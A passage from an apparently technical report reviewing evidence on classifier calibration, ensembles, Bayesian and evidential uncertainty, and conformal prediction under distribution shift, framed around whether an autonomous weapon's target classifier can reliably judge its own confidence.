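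Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift increased, for every method. Each cell in the table gives the calibration error, in points, at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the shifted test sets, so a quarter of those sets had an error at least as large as the last number.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.7 / 12.7 / 28.8 | 5.7 / 10.2 / 16.4 | 4.1 / 9.7 / 13.5 |
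| Temperature scaling | 2.2 / 4.9 / 18.0 | 3.1 / 7.2 / 12.9 | 5.5 / 11.3 / 14.9 |
| Dropout | 2.1 / 3.4 / 17.4 | 1.7 / 4.3 / 10.9 | 4.3 / 8.5 / 11.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.1 / 3.7 / 11.0 | 2.2 / 3.2 / 5.3 | 4.4 / 10.0 / 14.1 |

On images, temperature scaling was better than no scaling, but much of its benefit disappeared on the harder test sets. On CIFAR-10, its calibration error rose from 4.9 points at the median to 18.0 at the upper quartile. On the advertisements, it was worse than no scaling at all three percentiles. A temperature that suits the validation data is wrong for other data, and can be either too high or too low.

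Deep ensembles did best on the harder image sets. Model size doesn't seem to explain this, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy shift. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. The advantage depends on the networks disagreeing where they are wrong. On the advertisements, however, the ensemble's calibration error was about the same as the ordinary network's.

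Good results on clean data were also a poor guide to results under shift. On the digits, the method that learned a range of values for every weight had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images but gave the best probabilities by a wide margin once the shift was large. It was hard to make work on larger datasets.

In another test, which resembles the weapon's gate, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix of those classes and 60 others absent from the training data. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time. Any answer about a new class must be wrong, so this figure depends on the proportion of new-class sequences in the test. A weapon's developers would not know in advance what proportion of the objects it met would be of kinds missing from its training data.

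### Newer and larger image models

The networks of 2019 were small by current standards and were trained on fairly little data. Newer image models are usually pretrained on very large, varied datasets, and there is good evidence that this improves their calibration under shift.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compares three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin) on ImageNet, 95 corrupted versions of it and two sets of new photographs. On clean images, the newer networks' confidence was too low. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 9.4 points, while the older ViT was right 81.8% of the time with an error of 3.8. As corruption increased, the newer networks' calibration error fell. On 10,000 photographs that other researchers later collected by ImageNet's original procedure, calibration error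 also fell for the newer networks, by 2.2 to 3.7 points, but rose for the older ones by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

Part of this improvement comes from two errors cancelling out. Shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, which can offset a network's existing underconfidence. For example, a classifier might be right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 77% and its confidence doesn't change, the gap between average confidence and accuracy disappears, even though the classifier hasn't responded to the shift. Hekler and colleagues also found that the newer networks moved less towards overconfidence than the older ones, so cancellation doesn't explain all of the improvement.

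Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error on clean images from 9.4 points to 1.6. For EVA, however, it increased calibration error at the two highest levels of corruption, by 1.8 and 3.4 points compared with no scaling. Tuning such a model for the best calibration on clean images may therefore make its confidence less reliable under severe shift.

Corrupted photographs are an artificial test. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with shifts that occur in practice, including new hospital scanners, different staining of tissue samples and new locations for wildlife cameras. Models that started from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated under these shifts than models trained from scratch. A further comparison indicated that the gain came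 from the pretraining, not from the models' size. Ensembles of three models also improved calibration, and an ensemble of pretrained models gave the best results overall.

Models that learn from pairs of images and captions can classify pictures without training on the task, by matching each image to the names of the possible classes. For one such model, *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 4.4 points and an accuracy of 74.3% over classes from ten image collections. The error ranged from 1.6 points on one collection of everyday objects to 9.1 on satellite images.

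These results improve on those from 2019, but there are limits to how far they carry over to a new task. When Hekler and colleagues adapted their networks to photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the images, calibration error again rose with classification error, even in the newer networks. They attribute the earlier robustness to extensive pretraining on similar images, which specialised fields often lack. Military radar imaging could well be one such field. ConvNeXt still had the lowest calibration error of the networks tested on the lesions, so the newer design kept some advantage.

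Roschewitz and colleagues also found that improving calibration under shift often worsened it in ordinary conditions. For single models, their most effective adjustment was to choose the temperature using the ordinary validation images plus about a tenth as many unrelated pictures of textures. Adding the textures improved calibration under shift on every task, however little they resembled the shifted images, but sometimes made it substantially worse on familiar images. Lowering confidence on all images would produce the same pattern without the model detecting any change.

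The least favourable recent results come from *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), the study whose images are closest to a weapon's view of the ground. It tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into features, on four sets of satellite and aerial images. Eight had been pretrained on such images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The study kept each encoder fixed, trained only a final layer for the task, and then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels. The accuracy figures below are averages over all 16 encoders.

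| Condition | Accuracy | ECE, pretrained on photographs | ECE, pretrained on satellite and aerial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 66% | 7 | 17 |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 47% | 19 | 33 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 24 | 40 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 39 | 56 |
| Sensor noise, level 3 | 15% | 43 | 69 |

At level 5, cloud covers the whole image, so a human analyst might be no more than 15% accurate. A calibrated classifier with that accuracy would be about 15% confident, but nearly all of these classifiers remained far too confident. Pretraining on images of the right kind did not help. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that those encoders learned to ignore disturbances, so their features, and the confidence computed from them, change little when the image deteriorates. This resembles the feature collapse described earlier. The evidence is a correlation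 across only eight encoders, which also differ in design and size, and one whose features changed little under corruption was the least overconfident of all.

None of the repairs tested was sufficient. At cloud level 3, temperature scaling left the average error of the satellite and aerial group at 40 points. Ensembles gave a partial improvement at that level, but their five final layers received the same features from one shared encoder, so the test was weaker than one with fully separate networks. A probabilistic final layer roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 3.6 points to 10.8.

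Choosing the best-calibrated encoder beforehand would not have worked either. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by calibration error on clean images and again under cloud at level 3. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.07, where 1 means identical and about 0 means unrelated. Rejecting the least confident 10% of images raised accuracy on clean data, but the gain shrank to zero as the corruption became severe.

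The severity of the shift explains much of the difference between this study and the more favourable ones. Pretrained models hold up fairly well under moderate, realistic changes, but Lehmann and colleagues also tested conditions in which most answers were wrong. They didn't retrain the encoders, as Roschewitz and colleagues did, so fully retrained models might do better. But relying on the favourable results in a weapon would require knowing how severe its current shift is, which a laboratory calibration score doesn't measure.

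### Confidence stated in words

A user can also ask a language model to state a probability along with its answer, which is often the only option when a company doesn't release the model's internal probabilities. The stated number is generated text, and it need not match those internal probabilities.

Some models judge well how likely their answers are to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models, all since superseded. It graded each answer with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and guessing at random among four options while stating 25% confidence averages 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both averaged 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute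 per question (0.105). The larger model in each generation did better than the smaller. But five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing at 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, had the worst score, 0.367.

A quarter of the questions were about details that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models tended to state 25% confidence for these, an encouraging sign that they can recognise their own ignorance. However, a model can tell from the wording of such a question that it cannot know the answer, whereas an image from an unfamiliar angle may contain no equivalent clue.

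The study tested hard questions rather than a controlled change of conditions, as did *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026). Michael and colleagues fixed their analysis plan in advance and found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. If a shift acts like an increase in difficulty, stated confidence should become too high as accuracy falls.

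The few direct tests on damaged inputs support that expectation. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tests models that take in text, images and sound together and label their own confidence as low, medium or high. Corrupting all three inputs at once raised the average calibration error of four models from 5.8 points to 10.5, and the share of wrong answers labelled "high" from 17% to 32%. The calibration figures are approximate because there are only three labels, but the rise in confident errors doesn't depend on how one converts the labels into numbers.

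Smaller models, of a size that might fit on a drone, seem worse at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that report close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Their internal probabilities separate right from wrong answers substantially better than their stated confidence does. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a similar gap in two models tested on realistically degraded images. Temperature scaling didn't solve the problem in that study, because rescaling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if the stated numbers don't already differ.

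These findings suggest that part of the failure lies in how models report their confidence, and that developers could work around it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models contain well-calibrated information about their accuracy, along a direction in their internal activity almost unrelated to the one that controls stated confidence. Reading the first direction and adjusting the second to match greatly reduced calibration error. This correction still needs examples with known answers to learn how the internal signal relates to accuracy. Like a fitted temperature, that relationship may not hold in conditions the examples did not cover.

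## Ensembles, Bayesian methods and a model's estimate of its own ignorance

A classifier may give a 60% probability that an image shows a tank for two reasons. The image may be so blurred that only six in ten images that look like it show a tank, in which case more training data wouldn't help. Or the classifier may have been trained on too few similar images to estimate how often they show a tank. Researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce. Under distribution shift, a self-check needs to measure epistemic uncertainty, but a single softmax score can't separate it from aleatoric uncertainty. Several methods therefore produce a range of probabilities for each input and treat the width of that range as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

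### Splitting the uncertainty

Suppose $M$ networks each give a set of class probabilities, $p_1$ to $p_M$, for the same image. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H[p] = -\sum_k p(k)\log_2 p(k)$, which for two classes runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (an even split). The standard decomposition, which Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, sets out in its Bayesian form, is

$$\underbrace{H\Big[\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m H[p_m]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

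The total is the entropy of the average prediction, and the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the separate predictions. The remainder, $I$, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of network. It is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities. Three invented cases show how it works:

| Probability of "tank" from three networks | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
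|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 99%, 80%, 1% | 60% | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same average, so a gate that uses only the average cannot distinguish them. The decomposition separates them by attributing most of the uncertainty in the middle row to ignorance. But if the object in the bottom row is a decoy, all three networks are wrong and the epistemic estimate is still zero.

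The size of the epistemic part also depends on the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) defines the epistemic part as the expected reduction in loss from learning the true probabilities. Entropy corresponds to logarithmic loss. If the loss only counts wrong answers, the epistemic part is zero whenever every network picks the same class, even if one network gives that class a probability of 99% and another gives it 55%.

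Hoarau asks when such an estimate deserves trust. He calls a two-class predictor epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same spread of predictions, the average prediction matches the actual frequency. He proves that for such a predictor, the spread adds no information about the right answer once the average is known. Images in the top and middle rows would both be tanks 60% of the time, so a gate that already used the average would gain nothing from the spread. The spread would be useful mainly as a warning that conditions had changed. But this kind of calibration, like the ordinary kind, holds only for a particular distribution.

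### Ensembles that agree on the same error

The networks in a deep ensemble usually have the same design and training data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, explain that such methods assume that, with enough data, the trained models will agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Ordinary training pushes the models to agree on the training data, but not to disagree anywhere else.

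The assumption often holds well enough to be useful, as the strong results for ensembles in the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues suggest. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that ensembles capture the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from randomness in training, and that this appears to be the larger part. Errors that every training run shares are a different matter. If $p$ is the true probability of "tank" and $\bar p$ is the ensemble's average, then

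$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - p)^2 = (\bar p - p)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - \bar p)^2.$$

The left side is the networks' average squared error. An ensemble can compute only the last term, because the middle one contains the unknown $p$. Suppose that only 10% of vehicles with a certain appearance are tanks, but three networks give 88%, 90% and 92%. The shared error contributes 0.64 and the disagreement less than 0.0003. *Position* (2025), which argues that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, shows this on synthetic data with almost no noise. Where the average prediction was systematically wrong, a deep ensemble gave low estimates of epistemic uncertainty and wrongly counted the error as noise.

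In a more realistic test, *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) used medical records to train models to predict from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care whether the patient would die in hospital. The researchers then multiplied one randomly chosen input by factors of 10 to 10,000. A good uncertainty measure should distinguish the corrupted records from the originals more easily as the factor grows. But for most methods, including ordinary ensembles, the AUROC on this task fell far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models were more certain about the corrupted records. This fits the ReLU theorem described earlier, since an ensemble's networks can all approach 100% confidence in the same answer.

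One exception was an anchored ensemble, which pulls each network towards its own random set of weights. This forces some diversity but slightly reduces predictive performance. Ulmer and colleagues also withheld from training groups of patients defined by characteristics such as ethnicity, diagnosis or type of admission. Newborns, who differed most from the other patients, were the only group that any method recognised as unfamiliar. Some of the other groups may have been similar enough to the training patients for the predictions to remain sound, but that cannot explain the failure on corrupted inputs.

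The networks in an ensemble can also be too alike to disagree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) finds this in networks for data made up of linked points. The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and they kept agreeing under covariate shift while their errors grew. Adding members may not help. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) treats each ensemble as one member of a larger ensemble and finds that these sub-ensembles disagree less as they grow, even in the gaps between training points. This happens because averages over many networks resemble each other, whether or not there are data nearby. Very wide single networks show a similar pattern.

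### What a Bayesian posterior leaves out

Bayesian methods derive the range of predictions from probability theory. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights $w$ before training. The training data $\mathcal{D}$ turn it into a posterior, $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$, which favours weights that explain the data well. The prediction is an average over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

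The spread of $p(y \mid x, w)$ under the posterior measures epistemic uncertainty. It is correct only relative to the prior and the set of models considered. If every model in the set classifies every vehicle as a tank or a truck, posterior uncertainty cannot represent the possibility that an object is neither.

Large networks have too many weights for exact Bayesian calculation, so poor results might come from crude approximations. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive sampling method that approximates the posterior closely. They compared the results with ordinary training, which finds the single most probable set of weights. The Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, but on heavily pixelated versions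 its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the ordinary network.

Bayesian neural networks can handle shifted inputs worse than ordinarily trained ones. In a dataset of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are black, with a value of 0, in every training image. A weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by 0, so the training data provide no information about it. Izmailov and colleagues prove that its posterior is then the same as its prior, provided the prior treats that weight as independent of the others. Each network drawn from the posterior therefore has a random weight there. If fog or sensor noise brightens the corners, these random weights multiply nonzero values and disturb every later layer. Ordinary training avoids this because it penalises large weights, which pushes weights that have no effect on predictions to 0, so the trained network ignores the corners.

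Black pixels are one case of a problem that arises whenever some weighted sum of inputs is constant across the training data, as it might be if a weapon's sensor always left one strip of the image dark. The damage varied with the type of shift. Under added brightness or fog, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing on the digits, while an ensemble of ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. The Bayesian networks were much more competitive on rotated, stretched or displaced digits. On photographs from another collection, they beat a single ordinary network but not an ensemble.

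These figures measure accuracy. Random weights should also make the sampled networks disagree, so a gate that used their disagreement might still work in some of these cases. But the results show that a more exact posterior is not necessarily safer under shift. Izmailov and colleagues improved the results with a prior that keeps weights small in directions along which the training data never vary, and another that limits the sum of the weights. Each prior builds in an assumption about how the network should respond to changes absent from the training data.

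### Evidential networks and the problem of rewarding honesty

Ensembles and Bayesian methods need many networks, which takes time and computing power. Evidential deep learning trains a single network to output its own uncertainty. For each class $k$, the network gives a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$. In the standard version, which Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, describe,

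$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

The numbers $\alpha_k$ define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Evidence of 8 for "tank" and 0 for "truck" gives a 90% probability of "tank" with an uncertainty $u$ of 20%. Evidence of 89 and 9 gives the same probability but lowers $u$ to 2%.

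Some defence researchers want this kind of self-check. DAIS's *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* proposes it for target classification, so that a system can alert decision makers when it can no longer give reliable recommendations. The page reports tests only on simulated and academic data.

An ordinary classifier learns probabilities because losses such as squared error are lowest, on average, when it outputs the true ones. An evidential network is harder to train because it outputs a whole distribution $Q$ over probabilities, while each training example still supplies just one label. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, asked whether any of the proposed losses reward an accurate $Q$. They required the expected uncertainty never to rise as the sample grows, and to fall at some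 point. They also required $Q$ to shrink to a single point at the true probabilities with unlimited data.

Their first theorem concerns losses that average an ordinary loss over $Q$. If the ordinary loss is convex, as squared error and logarithmic loss are, the best $Q$ is a single point, however small the sample. Suppose a coin has landed heads three times in four tosses. Reporting exactly 75% for heads gives a squared error of 0.0625 if the next toss is heads and 0.5625 if it is tails. Spreading the report evenly over 50% and 100% has the same average but gives 0.125 for heads and 0.625 for tails. The spread adds its variance, 0.0625, to the error whichever way the coin lands. A network trained this way therefore learns to report complete certainty about the probability of heads after four tosses.

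Developers counter this with a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, for moving $Q$ away from a uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues gave two further theorems: above a certain $\lambda$, the uncertainty never vanishes, and below another, the network still reports complete certainty. Shen and colleagues found an error in both proofs, which assign the entropy of a single point the value 0 instead of minus infinity. The theorem on small $\lambda$ fails once corrected. But Shen and colleagues replaced the theorem on large $\lambda$ with a stronger one that covers every positive $\lambda$. For the logarithmic loss and a uniform starting distribution, the ideal output is

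$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{p(k \mid x)}{\lambda},$$

where $p(k \mid x)$ is the true probability of class $k$. The size of the training set doesn't appear in the formula. If the true probabilities are 90% and 10%, $\lambda = 0.1$ gives $\alpha = (10, 2)$ and an uncertainty of 17%, while $\lambda = 0.01$ gives $(91, 11)$ and 2%. The engineer's choice of $\lambda$ sets the reported ignorance. In experiments on real data, the epistemic estimates likewise stayed almost constant as the training set grew and accuracy improved.

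A better loss might still exist. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore considered any loss $L(Q, y)$ that compares a reported distribution with one observed label. They call it proper if a learner whose actual belief is $Q$ can never lower its expected loss by reporting something else. Their theorem for classification states that no loss is proper in either of two cases:

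- The loss varies almost continuously with the report, and one report has a lower loss than another on label $y$ exactly when it gives $y$ a higher average probability.
- For some label $y$ and two reports $Q$ and $\bar Q$, the report $\bar Q$ gives $y$ a lower average probability and yet has a lower loss on it, and $\sum_{y_k \neq y} [L(\bar Q, y_k) - L(\bar Q, y)] \le \sum_{y_k \neq y} [L(Q, y_k) - L(Q, y)]$.

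With two classes, the second condition means that $\bar Q$ scores better than $Q$ whichever label occurs, so a learner that arrives at $Q$ gets a better score by reporting $\bar Q$ instead. A similar theorem covers predictions of continuous quantities.

With two classes, the squared error of the average probability satisfies the first condition, taken literally, and an accurate report minimises the expected loss. But so does every other report with the same average, so this loss gives no incentive to get the spread right. A single label depends on $Q$ only through its average, so the beliefs in the top two rows of the earlier table (60%, 60%, 60% and 99%, 80%, 1%) give each label the same probability. Any given report therefore has the same expected loss under both beliefs, and no loss can make the accurate report strictly best in each case.

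Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions do not cover every possible loss, but conclude that learning epistemic uncertainty seems to require a prior, whose choice affects the answer. Shen and colleagues reply that the 2023 result applies only to losses computed from single labels. A network can instead learn to match a target distribution that engineers construct in another way. They trained many networks on random subsets of the data, then trained a single network to reproduce the range of those networks' predictions. This "bootstrap distillation" was among the best methods at detecting unfamiliar images and wrong answers, and its uncertainty did fall with more data. The single network still inherits any error that all the original networks share.

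Another way to get around the result is to collect several independent labels for the same input, which shows how much the answer varies. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) proves that training on such groups of labels brings the estimates closer to a form of calibration that covers the whole distribution $Q$. For a weapon, this might mean asking several analysts to label each training image. That would improve the estimates for similar images, but would not supply labels for conditions nobody had photographed.

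Defenders of evidential networks now make weaker claims about them. Liu and colleagues offer a Bayesian interpretation of the method, but accept that it uses a single estimate of the weights and that its uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) adopts the view that the method is a useful heuristic, not an exact measure. Shen and colleagues regard evidential networks as detectors of unfamiliar inputs that can work well in practice even though they don't measure ignorance.

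### Adding a separately built model

If networks trained together share errors, one remedy is to have another team build a second model and let the weapon fire only when the two agree. Suppose each model sorts images into tanks and trucks and gets 10% wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of all images, and they would be wrong on 1.2% of the images they agreed on.

Software engineers tested the same idea decades ago. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had programmers at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The programmers worked separately, and their programs were individually very reliable. But in a million tests, several programs failed on the same input far more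 often than they would have if their failures were independent. People who work separately can still find the same parts of a problem difficult.

Models from different developers also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This avoids counting agreement on easy questions as a sign of dependence. If models picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, two of them would agree a third of the time. The study finds substantial correlation, and more of it among more accurate models, so better models are not necessarily better checks on each other. The study covers language models, and target recognisers might behave differently, especially if they use different sensors.

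Errors can coincide even if the models share no flaw, because some images are harder than others. Suppose one image in ten is hard, and each model errs on 82% of hard images and 2% of easy ones, independently on any given image. Each model's overall error rate is still 10%, but 7.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong, six times the earlier figure. If bad weather makes half the images hard, 40% of the agreed answers are wrong. Agreement falls only from 94% to 83% of images, which gives little sign of how much worse the answers have become.

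Engineers can measure how often two models fail together by testing both on the same labelled images, and the result may justify using the pair. A gate that requires the models to agree is another selective classifier, so the counting bound of Geifman and El-Yaniv applies to it. The bound holds only while the mix of easy and hard images stays the same as in the test.

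## Conformal prediction and the exchangeability assumption

Unlike calibration and ensembles, which try to make a model's confidence estimates more accurate, conformal prediction gives a guarantee even when those estimates are poor. It replaces the model's single answer with a set of labels that contains the correct one with a probability engineers choose in advance, such as 95%. The guarantee holds for any model and any number of labelled calibration examples, provided that those examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Distribution shift generally violates this condition, so engineers need to know how much of the guarantee still holds after a shift and what information would restore it.

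### From 999 labelled images to a guarantee

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a common version called split conformal prediction. It needs a trained classifier, a separate set of labelled images for calibration, and a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when label $y$ fits image $x$ badly. One such score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to $y$. With 999 calibration images and a target of 95%, the steps are:

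1. Compute the score of each calibration image with its correct label.
2. Sort the 999 scores and take the 950th smallest as the threshold $q$. The position is 0.95 × (999 + 1), rounded up if necessary.
3. For a new image, output every label whose score is at most $q$.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8. The set then includes every label with a probability of at least 20%, so an image that the classifier rates 70% tank, 25% truck and 5% missile launcher gets the set "tank, truck". A worse classifier gives low probabilities to more of the correct labels, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. The guarantee can therefore hold even for a bad model, but its predictions will be less specific.

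Let $S_1$ to $S_{999}$ be the calibration scores, and let $S_{1000}$ be the score of the new image with its correct label. The proof concerns the rank of $S_{1000}$ and works even if nobody knows that label. The set contains the correct label exactly when $S_{1000} \le q$, meaning that $S_{1000}$ is no larger than the 950th smallest calibration score. If there are no ties, this is the same as $S_{1000}$ being among the 950 smallest of all 1,000 scores.

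The next step is the only one that uses exchangeability. **If the 1,000 cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000.** Therefore

$$\Pr\{Y \in C(X)\} = \Pr\{\text{rank of } S_{1000} \le 950\} = \frac{950}{1000} = 95\%,$$

where $X$ is the new image, $Y$ its correct label and $C(X)$ the set. Ties can only raise the probability.

Cases drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable, but independence isn't necessary. If engineers draw images at random from a fixed archive without replacing them, each draw affects the next, yet every order remains equally likely. Exchangeability fails if the 999 calibration images show missiles from the side and the new one shows them from above. If overhead images are harder for the classifier, the new score is more likely to be near rank 1,000 than near rank 1.

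The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new images. If the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, the coverage from a particular set of 999 follows a beta distribution with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so an unlucky calibration set could give 94%. With fewer than 19 calibration images, the position in step 2 is beyond the end of the list, so the method has to output every label.

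### What 95% coverage permits without any shift

Suppose that a weapon fires whenever the prediction set contains only "tank". It meets 1,000 vehicles, 10 tanks and 990 trucks, in the same conditions as in calibration. Coverage of 95% allows 50 prediction sets to omit the correct label. If all 50 belong to trucks and contain only "tank", and every other set contains only the correct label, the weapon would fire at 50 trucks and 10 tanks. Five shots in six would hit trucks, even though coverage is exactly 95%.

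Coverage is an average over all vehicles, but the weapon fires only at those with one particular output. Geifman and El-Yaniv's earlier bound is more relevant to a weapon because it applies to the error rate among accepted cases, but it also assumes no distribution shift.

The ordinary guarantee is called marginal coverage. Two stronger versions hold for narrower groups of cases:

$$\text{class-conditional:}\quad \Pr\{Y \in C(X) \mid Y = y\} \ge 1-\alpha \ \text{ for every label } y,$$

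$$\text{input-conditional:}\quad \Pr\{Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\} \ge 1-\alpha \ \text{ for almost every input } x.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate, 5% in the example.

Engineers can achieve class-conditional coverage by computing a separate threshold for each class from that class's calibration images. This prevents all ten tanks from being among the 50 misses, which marginal coverage permits. It doesn't solve the weapon's problem, because about 50 of the 990 trucks may still get the label "tank" alone.

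It can even make that outcome certain. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a label with too few calibration examples enters every set. If the calibration images have the same mix as the field, 999 of them include about ten tanks, fewer than the 19 that a 95% threshold requires, so every set includes "tank". With only two labels, a set misses a truck only when it contains "tank" alone, which will happen for about one truck in twenty.

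Class-conditional coverage is guaranteed for each class separately, so it still holds when class frequencies change, as long as the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. But as described earlier, when tanks become rarer, most "tank" answers can become wrong even while coverage for trucks stays at 95%.

### Why coverage cannot hold for every input

Input-conditional coverage is closer to what people usually want from a statement about a single case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, the doctor's statements could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

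Earlier researchers had proved that no useful method can achieve exact input-conditional coverage for all distributions when inputs vary continuously. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that covers any kind of label. Let $x$ be any image and $y$ any label, however absurd. Now suppose there is a second world where nearly all cases come from the original distribution, but a tiny share $\varepsilon$ are the image $x$ with $y$ as its correct label. In that world $x$ has a positive probability and its label is $y$, so the method must include $y$ in the set for $x$ at least 95% of the time.

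A method that sees only $n$ labelled cases can hardly tell the two worlds apart, because the probability of any result differs between them by at most $n\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the method must also include $y$ at least 95% of the time in the original world. The same argument applies to every label, correct or not, so the method is only as informative as a program that ignores the image and lists all labels 95% of the time and none the rest of the time.

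Digital images take finitely many values, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But the argument still holds approximately when the chance of seeing the exact same image twice is negligible, as it is with battlefield photographs.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker requirement would help, namely 95% coverage within every group of inputs that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. A crude way to meet it is to raise the marginal target to $1-\alpha\delta$, which is 99.5% for groups of at least 10%. Even if all the remaining 0.5% of misses fall in one such group, its miss rate is only 5%. However, this makes predictions much wider for all inputs. Their main theorem, for numerical predictions from continuously varying inputs, is that no method can give essentially narrower predictions on average than this crude one.

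Engineers can guarantee coverage for a few groups that they define in advance. For example, they could compute separate thresholds for side views and overhead views if they have enough labelled images of both. This becomes harder with richer collections of groups. One natural collection contains every group of inputs that lie within some distance of some point, so that each case belongs to groups of similar cases. Barber and colleagues prove that, for this collection, if the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data, the crude method is again the best available once each input contains at least $2n+1$ numbers, where $n$ is the number of labelled cases. With 999 labelled cases, the limit is 1,999 numbers, which is fewer than the 2,025 in a black-and-white image of 45 by 45 pixels.

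Later work gets around the theorem by adding assumptions or weakening the guarantee. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes a method that achieves approximate conditional coverage, assuming the scores follow a mixture distribution. According to *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026), most methods for non-exchangeable data still guarantee only marginal coverage.

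The impossibility result also limits protection against covariate shift. A shift can concentrate the inputs on any small group, such as trucks in snow at dusk, so a method that kept 95% coverage under every covariate shift, without information about which one had occurred, would have input-conditional coverage. Any useful repair therefore needs some information about the shift.

### How far coverage can fall

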